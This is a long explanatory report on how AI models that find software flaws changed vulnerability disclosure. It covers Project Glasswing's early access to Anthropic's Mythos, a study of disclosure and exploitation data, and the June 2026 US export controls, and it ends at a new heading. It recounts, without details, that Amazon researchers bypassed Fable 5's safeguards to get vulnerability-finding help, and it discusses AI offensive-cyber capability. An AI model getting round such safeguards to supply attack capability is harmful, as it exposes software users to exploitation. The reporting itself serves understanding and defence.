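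Open-source maintainers had been arguing since April about how to disclose flaws found by AI models. Some participants in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* wanted to treat any such flaw as already public. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle later noted that kernel developers and the makers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, complained that his team's procedures were "bursting at the seams" from handling so many reports in private.

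Even so, Stanley doubted the argument that others could easily rediscover a flaw. Public AI services are slow and expensive, he wrote, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw with one is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. His objection is fair for a search that starts from nothing, and it supports embargoes on flaws that have left no public trace. It doesn't apply to Madhavapeddy's case, because the agents there had a clue that removed most of the search. Together, the two positions suggest that an embargo can still work until the first public sign of a fix, but protects very little after that.

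The obvious remedy for projects that develop in the open is to release a fix as soon as it exists. Willy Tarreau, a maintainer who had predicted the end of embargoes, was already doing this and leaving unneeded details out of his change descriptions. Yves-Alexis Perez, a Debian developer, objected in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that quiet fixes also hide the danger from the distributions that must pass them on. His colleagues did not have time to read every change in every project, so they missed some fixes when nobody warned them. A short embargo could be a compromise, since the linux-distros rules allow one of a single day or, in extreme cases, a few hours.

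## Project Glasswing and the measured effects of early access

Members of Microsoft's early-warning program and the linux-distros list learn about particular flaws. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead chose organizations and gave them a model to search their own code for flaws. Most of the largest members publish the flaws they fix, so Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, could estimate the effect of early access.

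### Who got the model, and when

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with 12 launch partners, including itself. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. All are headquartered in the United States. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but does not name them.

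Members could use Mythos Preview to defend their own systems and to search open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by April 7, so its effects could have begun in March.

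IBM joined on May 19. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. Many of the organizations work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, but *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't list them. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

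That estimate is the closest thing to a published selection rule. It ranks organizations by the damage an attack on their code could do, whereas the linux-distros list admits members based on their record of shipping fixes quickly. A company that makes insulin pumps for 50,000 people would fall far short of 100 million, no matter how badly an attack could hurt those people, and would need Anthropic to make an exception. Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not name the 150 organizations, so outsiders can't check how consistently it applied the figure.

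Companies in China and Russia could not join at any stage. Since September 2025, the ban has also covered companies operating anywhere if their majority owners are in places Anthropic does not serve. Independent vulnerability researchers also had no access to Mythos, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate program.

Anthropic opened access much further on October 6, when it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. That program had previously given vetted security teams the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. All three tiers of the new version include the Mythos model of the day. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) sets out who can apply:

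- The Defense tier is for work such as responding to attacks and analyzing malware. It is open to security teams, companies that run critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source projects, and researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before.
- The Red Team tier also allows penetration testing with the owner's permission, and individuals cannot apply for it.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

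Independent researchers became eligible six months after the launch. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, so they keep the least restricted access even though many more people can now use the model. Customers accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). People outside the program can still use Anthropic's general-release models, but these block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

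### The case for starting small

The main argument for the first list is that many people use its members' software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, it can send the update to hundreds of millions of machines, including those in hospitals and schools that could never have used Mythos. Anthropic estimated that fixes by its first partners would reduce the risk for billions of people.

Time was also short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic had no safeguards it considered strong enough for a general release. If attackers were going to have such a model by winter, the months before then were most useful to organizations that could quickly repair a lot of widely used code.

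The programmer Simon Willison accepted this argument on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build excitement about it. But maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had recently said that AI-written reports had gone from mostly worthless to mostly real. Willison also looked up one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and found a recent fix in code that was indeed 27 years old. He thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, although he was not on the list.

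A shorter member list also lowers the chance of a leak. At an illustrative risk of 1% per member, Glasswing's growth from about 50 members to about 200 would raise the chance of at least one leak from 39% to 87%. Those figures assume that every member holds the same secret, but Glasswing members mostly held findings about their own products, so a break-in at Cisco would not reveal Apple's flaws. The members did share access to the model, and an intruder who stole a login could search anyone's code until Anthropic noticed. That risk is a good reason for strict security requirements, but a weaker reason to exclude a well-run organization because the list already has 50 names.

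### Objections to the list

Schneier and Lie thought a private company should not be deciding who is defended first, and they doubted that any company could decide well. They wrote on Schneier on Security that Anthropic had a limited staff and budget and would miss things, and that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. They took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness, and did not accuse it of bad faith. They expected regulation eventually, after a long consultation.

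Anthropic conceded part of this at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for such work "in the medium term". By October it had involved the US government in vetting applicants for the most sensitive tier. Anthropic no longer makes every decision alone, but people who depend on a hospital in another country have no more say than before, and an applicant from that country must now satisfy both the US government and Anthropic.

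Early access may also have given members a commercial advantage. Under Schneier and Lie's essay, a commenter called haarp asked whether a complete list of members existed and whether membership would influence customers, share prices or insurance fees. The launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but not their competitors Fortinet and SentinelOne, and JPMorganChase but not Citigroup or Bank of America. Some competitors may have been among the 40 unnamed organizations, which would make the public list misleading. No published study appears to have measured whether members won business.

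Anthropic responded in part by offering non-members something less powerful. In a May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it would give qualifying security teams the tools its partners had built for Mythos, to use with public models. It had also released Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the product's first three weeks, customers used it with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is far fewer than Glasswing members were finding, but it suggests that companies outside the program had some ability to defend themselves.

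Allies and small operators waited longest. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access with the June group, nearly two months after the launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic agreed that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and promised to expand much further abroad. But it said it would release Mythos-level abilities to everyone only after better safeguards were developed, and gave no date.

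Another reader of the essay questioned whether anybody needs a Mythos-level model to find flaws in industrial controls, medical devices or regional banking software, since experience shows that such software is usually very insecure. If that is right, its operators lost less by waiting for the model than the objection implies, and needed people to fix known flaws. Anthropic moved in this direction on October 8, when it started a program that sends engineers, as well as models, to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

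### Comparing firms with and without access

Glasswing's members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters, which took the figure from Anthropic's survey of some of them. That total doesn't show how many the members would have found without Mythos. Mosk tried to answer that question with public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE, and those 720 appear only in China's national database.

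The study covers 13 Glasswing firms: the 12 launch partners and IBM. It compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which could never have joined. A second comparison group consists of 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet. Some of these may have joined on June 2, so Mosk ends that comparison in May.

Mosk took the change at Glasswing firms and subtracted the change at firms without access over the same months, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The subtraction is meant to avoid crediting Mythos with the effects of other changes in 2026, such as better public models. An average Glasswing firm published 29 vulnerabilities a month in the half-year before the launch and 116 a month in the half-year after, about four times as many. Chinese firms together went from 157 a month to 193, about 1.2 times as many. If the Glasswing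 firms' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the Chinese rate, access multiplied them by 4 ÷ 1.2, or a little over three.

That result depends heavily on Microsoft and Google, which published about two thirds of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities from June to September. Mosk's main estimate works with logarithms, which limits the influence of the largest firms:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

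*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in one firm's products that became public in one month. Adding 1 keeps months with no vulnerabilities in the calculation. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more than Lenovo, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed for all firms at once. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it officially joined and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth that came with joining.

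Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. The estimate is rough because one group has only 13 firms. A method suited to small groups gives a range from about 40% to 240%.

The next table shows how much firms differed. The numbers are monthly averages from Mosk's records, and "before" covers January 2024 to March 2026.

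| Firm | Status at launch | Before | April–May 2026 | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | Partner | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation | Partner | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a launch partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Intel | Not a launch partner | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| Tenda | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |
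| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Apple and Cisco published hardly more than usual in the first two months, and then more than twice their usual amount. A firm has to confirm and repair a flaw before it publishes anything, so a delay is expected. Oracle's rate rose the most in the table, to about 26 times its earlier level.

### More flaws, and who found them

Many trivial reports could also have produced these numbers, so Mosk checked what kinds of flaws the firms were publishing. High-impact vulnerabilities, meaning those that could do more damage than the median, rose by about 150%. Vulnerabilities that a stranger could exploit over the network without an account roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file. AI models might have been expected to miss this last kind.

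The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports either. A vendor usually reserves a CVE ID after confirming a flaw and publishes the CVE later. At Glasswing firms, the typical wait between the two steps fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

The records of who found the flaws complicate the picture. The figures below are averages per Glasswing firm per month.

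| Credited finder | Before access | After access | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | 4 | 32 | 28 |
| Someone outside the firm | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 | 22 |

Internal finds grew eightfold, which is the best direct evidence that Mythos worked. But they make up only about a third of the increase, or about two fifths counting flaws that a vendor's own notice lists without crediting anyone. Outsiders account for more. Some worked for other Glasswing firms or for AI companies, but reports from people with no known employer also tripled, and they presumably used public models. Part of the 120% therefore probably reflects a general rush to search famous software for flaws, and Chinese router makers attracted much less of that attention.

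Vendors did not become slower at fixing the flaws that Mosk could follow. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor had a fix. Compared with other vendors, Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a relative slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, still typically passed on fixes for Glasswing vulnerabilities within a day.

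These records leave out the flaws whose repairs are most likely to be delayed. The Zero Day Initiative publishes its notice once a fix exists, so flaws that a vendor is still fixing do not appear. Glasswing members found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so, while the 13 firms published only about 470 more a month than they otherwise would have. Much of the difference must be flaws awaiting repair, although some were in other members' software and some probably never needed a public notice. The finding that fixing did not slow down therefore applies only to flaws that have been fixed.

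### What outside researchers did

Many independent researchers earn bounties for finding flaws in the products of firms like Microsoft and Apple, and in April those firms got a tool that competed with the researchers. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. He compared those who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code with those who had worked elsewhere.

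After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than would be expected from researchers with no such specialty. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Their chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change, so they seem to have switched to other vendors' code rather than quit. The absolute numbers are small, because most researchers report only a flaw or two a year. For the 981 who had done more than half their work on Glasswing code, the drop was about one flaw per researcher every two years.

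This is consistent with the tripling of outside reports to Glasswing firms, because newcomers with no credits in 2024 produced most of that increase while experienced specialists went elsewhere. The result is hopeful for vendors left off the list, since they got some attention from skilled people whom Mythos had displaced. However, the specialists' reports on Glasswing code were already declining gradually during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole 57%. Mosk also counts credited flaws rather than hours or income, so these data would not show whether a researcher was working twice as long for smaller bounties.

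### What attackers did

Attackers also learn from every published flaw, so a doubling of disclosures could have made users less safe. Mosk looked for evidence of this in two lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, one from CISA and a larger one from VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change measurably. Both before and after the launch, Glasswing firms published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months.

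When the share of published flaws that attackers use falls but the number they use stays the same, the drop mostly reflects an increase in published flaws. Suppose attackers use 7 of 400 published flaws, or 1.75%. If the firms then publish 1,200 and attackers still use 7, the share falls by two thirds to 0.58%, but the number of attacks is unchanged. The benefit comes from the additional 800 flaws, which appear to be weaknesses that attackers did not know about before publication and have not used since. Anyone who installs the fixes removes them.

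If Mythos also prevented attacks by helping defenders find the flaws that attackers would have used, the number of zero-days in use should have fallen along with their share, but that number has not dropped. Mosk thinks such an effect could take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used last summer. Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year.

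The counts are small throughout. Over the year around the launch, attackers exploited eight vulnerabilities at Chinese firms within three months of publication, compared with 59 at Glasswing firms. Mosk finds a statistically clear decline over one month when he compares Glasswing firms with Chinese firms, and over three months when he compares them with large non-Chinese firms, but not the other way round. He calls the evidence suggestive. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase. The number of vulnerabilities at Glasswing firms with publicly downloadable exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers have more exploits they could use.

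The observation windows are also short. VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit the HFS file server flaw about 80 days after its CVE appeared, too late to count in a one-month window. That flaw is outside the Glasswing group, though, because Horizon3 found it in somebody else's product. The study provides little evidence about what members did for software they do not own, and it doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes. If most users are slow to update, the extra flaws will stay exploitable on their machines for months, and attackers may not have needed them yet.

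### How much of the effect belongs to Mythos

The most serious doubt about the 120% figure is that Chinese firms were barred from other American models as well as Mythos. They could not use Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks after the Glasswing launch. Some of the apparent effect of Mythos in a comparison with Chinese firms could therefore come from access to American models in general.

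Mosk tested this for Opus 4.6 by estimating a separate jump for the Glasswing firms starting in February. With that jump included, the estimated effect of Mythos drops to about 63%, and the February jump is about 57%. Partners were already using Mythos in March, so some of the February jump may be due to Mythos. Mosk ran no similar test for GPT-5.5.

The large non-Chinese firms are a better check, because they could use the same public models. Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to theirs, much less than 120%, but this figure covers only April and May. The comparison with Chinese firms shows rises over February of about 27% and 68% in those two months, so the two comparisons roughly agree for that period. Most of the growth came from June on, when only the Chinese comparison is usable. Early access probably raised disclosures noticeably in the spring, but it is much less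 certain how much of the summer's increase came from Mythos.

Even the spring check has a flaw that would make the estimate too low. The 26 comparison firms supposedly lacked access to Mythos, but Anthropic reported in May that one of them, Cloudflare, had used it to find 2,000 bugs. Cloudflare was presumably one of the 40 unnamed organizations. Oracle may have been another, since Anthropic said in the same update that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If firms in the comparison group also had the model, subtracting their growth removes part of the model's effect from the estimate.

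Cloudflare's case also shows how poorly public disclosures track discoveries. It found those 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but the public record for April and May contains no new vulnerabilities in its products. Much of its software runs on its own servers, where it can fix a flaw without customers installing anything. JPMorganChase has no vulnerabilities in the record, before or after. For members like these, the study would show no benefit even if Mythos had found every flaw in their software.

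Anthropic chose partners with widely used products and large security teams rather than choosing at random, and some of them may have been planning to search harder anyway. Three checks give some reassurance. Glasswing and Chinese firms did not clearly diverge in the months before early access began. Mosk also found no effect when he tested a false launch date one year earlier, and leaving out any one partner made little difference. But the result describes what firms of this kind did with the model. A small vendor with one security engineer might find just as many flaws but fix very few.

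The published figures give no sign that officials used China's disclosure rules to hold flaws back in response to Glasswing, which would have distorted the comparison. If they had, Chinese vendors should have published fewer vulnerabilities themselves, and independent bodies outside China should have published a larger share. The vendors' own disclosures rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the independent share barely changed, from 63% to 61%. Mosk acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

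Another problem is that a few organizations and products dominate the Chinese numbers. Five firms, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities. VulDB, an independent service that records many of them for researchers, issued 172 identifiers for Chinese products in April but only 18 in July, before its numbers recovered in August. The dip came while Glasswing firms' disclosures were climbing, so it probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups in those months. When Mosk kept only 27 well-known Chinese technology firms in the comparison, the estimated rise was about 90%.

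### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI used a simpler count, adding up the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities disclosed each month by 21 organizations it chose for their reliable records. June 2026 had more than 3.5 times as many as any month before the Mythos announcement. The June total was about 1,500, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

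Both counts show a large increase, as expected given that they draw on the same public system and many of the same firms. Epoch AI's list mixes launch partners such as Microsoft and Google with firms such as Adobe, Intel and Samsung, and has no comparison group, so it can show how fast serious disclosures grew but not what early access contributed. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI had started a similar effort, and that more people may have looked for bugs after the publicity. Reports from outsiders tripled in Mosk's data, which fits the second explanation well.

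### Would a longer or shorter list have done better?

Neither count can settle whether the partner list should have been shorter or longer, because both come from a single list. A researcher would need to know how much the 40 unnamed organizations contributed and how much risk they added to judge a shorter list, and what a regional hospital supplier or a freelance bug hunter would have done with Mythos in April to judge a longer one. Mosk's data also don't measure the main drawback of a longer list, which is the chance that someone steals or misuses access to the model.

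The June expansion might have served as a test of early access, but Mosk had no way of knowing which of the 26 non-Chinese firms had joined. Disclosures by those firms rose afterwards by an estimated 34%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero. Oracle's disclosures rose sharply that summer, while Intel's stayed below their old average. If Oracle had Mythos and Intel did not, the contrast would suggest that access made a large difference. If both had it, the contrast would suggest that access matters less than what a firm does with it.

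The first members were already finding serious flaws much faster than they could publish fixes, so giving them more access would probably have added to the backlog more than it improved security. A new member with its own code and engineers adds some capacity for repairs. This suggests adding more vendors rather than giving existing ones more credits, provided the newcomers can keep the model secure. The case for admitting organizations that only operate software is weaker, because they would send their findings to the same overworked vendors.

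Anthropic could have learned more with little extra effort. It was never going to admit 150 organizations at once, and many of them must have been about equally deserving. If it had admitted that group in random order over a few months and later published the dates, researchers could have compared early and late entrants without the problems of comparing Microsoft with a Chinese router maker.

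## The June 2026 US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing by itself. On June 2, 2026, the day it added about 150 more, President Trump signed an executive order that offered the government a role in such choices. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, but AI companies now know that disagreeing with the government about a release can lead to such controls.

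### A voluntary order

Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Lobbying reportedly cut the limit from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

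The NSA director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials can share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public cannot check whether two similar models got the same treatment.

The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which had little chance of getting into Glasswing. But the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it is unclear how agencies will pay for these services or for the vulnerability clearinghouse the order created.

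Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to a Just Security article, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statutory power or a new law. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. The Commerce Department's export powers come from a 2018 statute, so the department could restrict a model without formally contradicting the order.

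### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities.

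Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

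Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, and the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which hinders people who use the model to repair software.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for the next few days the public could not use it, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

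*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reported that a third letter, dated June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 initially returned only for a set of US organizations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. The government thus still had influence over who received Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended.

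### A license requirement by private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that a public rule often follows these letters and that they usually concern specific customers, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person.

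The letter takes effect without public comment and with less internal review than an ordinary license application. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review those applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the letter and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, in the 2018 export-control law, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had apparently never used before. The second lets officials require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give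 some factual basis for that fear, but it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person in every country.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule covers engineers on temporary work visas but not US citizens or permanent residents.

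### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt to a server and gets a reply. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the server. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export, and the reach of the control depends on which one it is.

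- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, since ordinary users never receive them.
- Some outputs might count as controlled technology. For example, a reply that explained how to build a listed hacking tool could be information "necessary" for developing it. That would justify blocking such replies, but a ban on all foreign use would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not do so.
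- Access to the running model would cover every foreign user, as the letter did. This is the broadest reading and has the weakest support in existing rules.

Commerce itself had taken the opposite view of access for years. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to such use. The House may have meant only to confirm a power Commerce already had, but it would have had little reason to do so unless that power was in doubt.

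The government's best argument is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so access might eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count as an export, and cites an older example. Someone can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

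Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the letter. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which probably gave Legion most of what it had sued for. The legal question therefore remains open, and the department could make the same argument about another model.

### The government's case for acting fast

If a bypass gave the public all of Mythos 5's abilities, attackers would keep any zero-days they found before it was closed. A normal rule would be far too slow. The Commerce Department's 2021 rule on intrusion tools took effect more than four months after publication, whereas Anthropic turned the models off within hours of receiving a letter.

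Officials also say they tried to avoid imposing the controls. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the result was an operable cyber weapon. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company did not take the request seriously enough. A White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to We Got This Covered, which was relaying a Politico story. People close to Anthropic told Politico that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to pull the models and had provided no details of the threat.

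The main disagreement is over what new abilities the bypass gave people. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and neither appears to have published a rebuttal. If the tests were sound, turning off Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use another model.

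Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and said that this work belongs to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and called both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, and officials might reasonably have feared that the first bypass would lead to worse ones. But they have not published an assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether a shutdown was proportionate or a few days' warning would have been enough.

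### Who lost access

All Fable 5 users lost access to the model, whether or not they were foreign. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many defenders presumably went back to an older one. Partners that used Mythos 5 to search their own code had a harder time replacing it.

Allied defenders were worse off than American ones because the June 26 exemption did not cover most of them. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. The first organizations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, it wrote. Chatham House also argued that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis, and that tighter controls on valuable technology cannot fully prevent its spread.

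The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and over time would make foreign talent harder to recruit. The second letter exempted these employees, but only after two weeks.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic complied but called the event a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that new releases would essentially stop if every company had to recall a model over a narrow bypass. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

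Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. The government had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's remark made it easier to suspect that the order was a punishment, as did a report that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more charitable reading, in which officials worried about safety used the only legal tool immediately available, which happened to work by nationality. This reading better explains the quick withdrawal, though the withdrawal doesn't rule out punishment as a motive.

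### Compared with published list controls

The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and the June letter both limited who could receive tools that find or exploit flaws, but they worked very differently.

| | Published controls on intrusion tools | The June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any company's product that fits a technical description, in 42 member states | Two models from one company, for every foreign person |
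| Notice | Published text, and in the United States a chance to comment | None, and effect on the same day |
| Defensive work | Exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response since 2017 | None at first, then named organizations for Mythos 5 |
| Ways to challenge it | Comments, license applications and renegotiation | A license application, private talks or a lawsuit |
| Time to first major correction | Four years | Two weeks |

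Naming two products avoided the uncertainty about scope that the 2013 definition had caused. But the letter did not cover similar models from OpenAI or Chinese companies. A list entry based on measured hacking ability would have applied equally to every American developer, and to developers in any other country whose government adopted it.

The June letter treated defenders much more crudely than the American rule on intrusion tools does. That rule generally lets a seller supply even a civilian hospital in China without applying for a license, but under the letter a hospital in Germany could not use Fable 5 to check its own website. In a single evening, Anthropic would have struggled to apply an exemption for people who repair their own systems, since it could not even check nationality. But it could have kept serving the Glasswing partners it had already vetted if the first letter had exempted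 them.

The letter could be corrected far faster, because Lutnick could change it without the consent of other governments. But any correction depended on satisfying Lutnick, under conditions that nobody published. Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion and with staff free to meet officials every day, did so in 18 days, but a small developer might not have managed it at all.

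The government could have taken a middle course. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could publish a control in a holding category of the export list once they know which technical features worry them, so all developers would know the threshold. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can obtain them. With an agreed scale, officials could demand a fix for a minor bypass and reserve a shutdown for a severe one. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate these risks and remedies proportionate to them.

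### Whether this amounts to licensing

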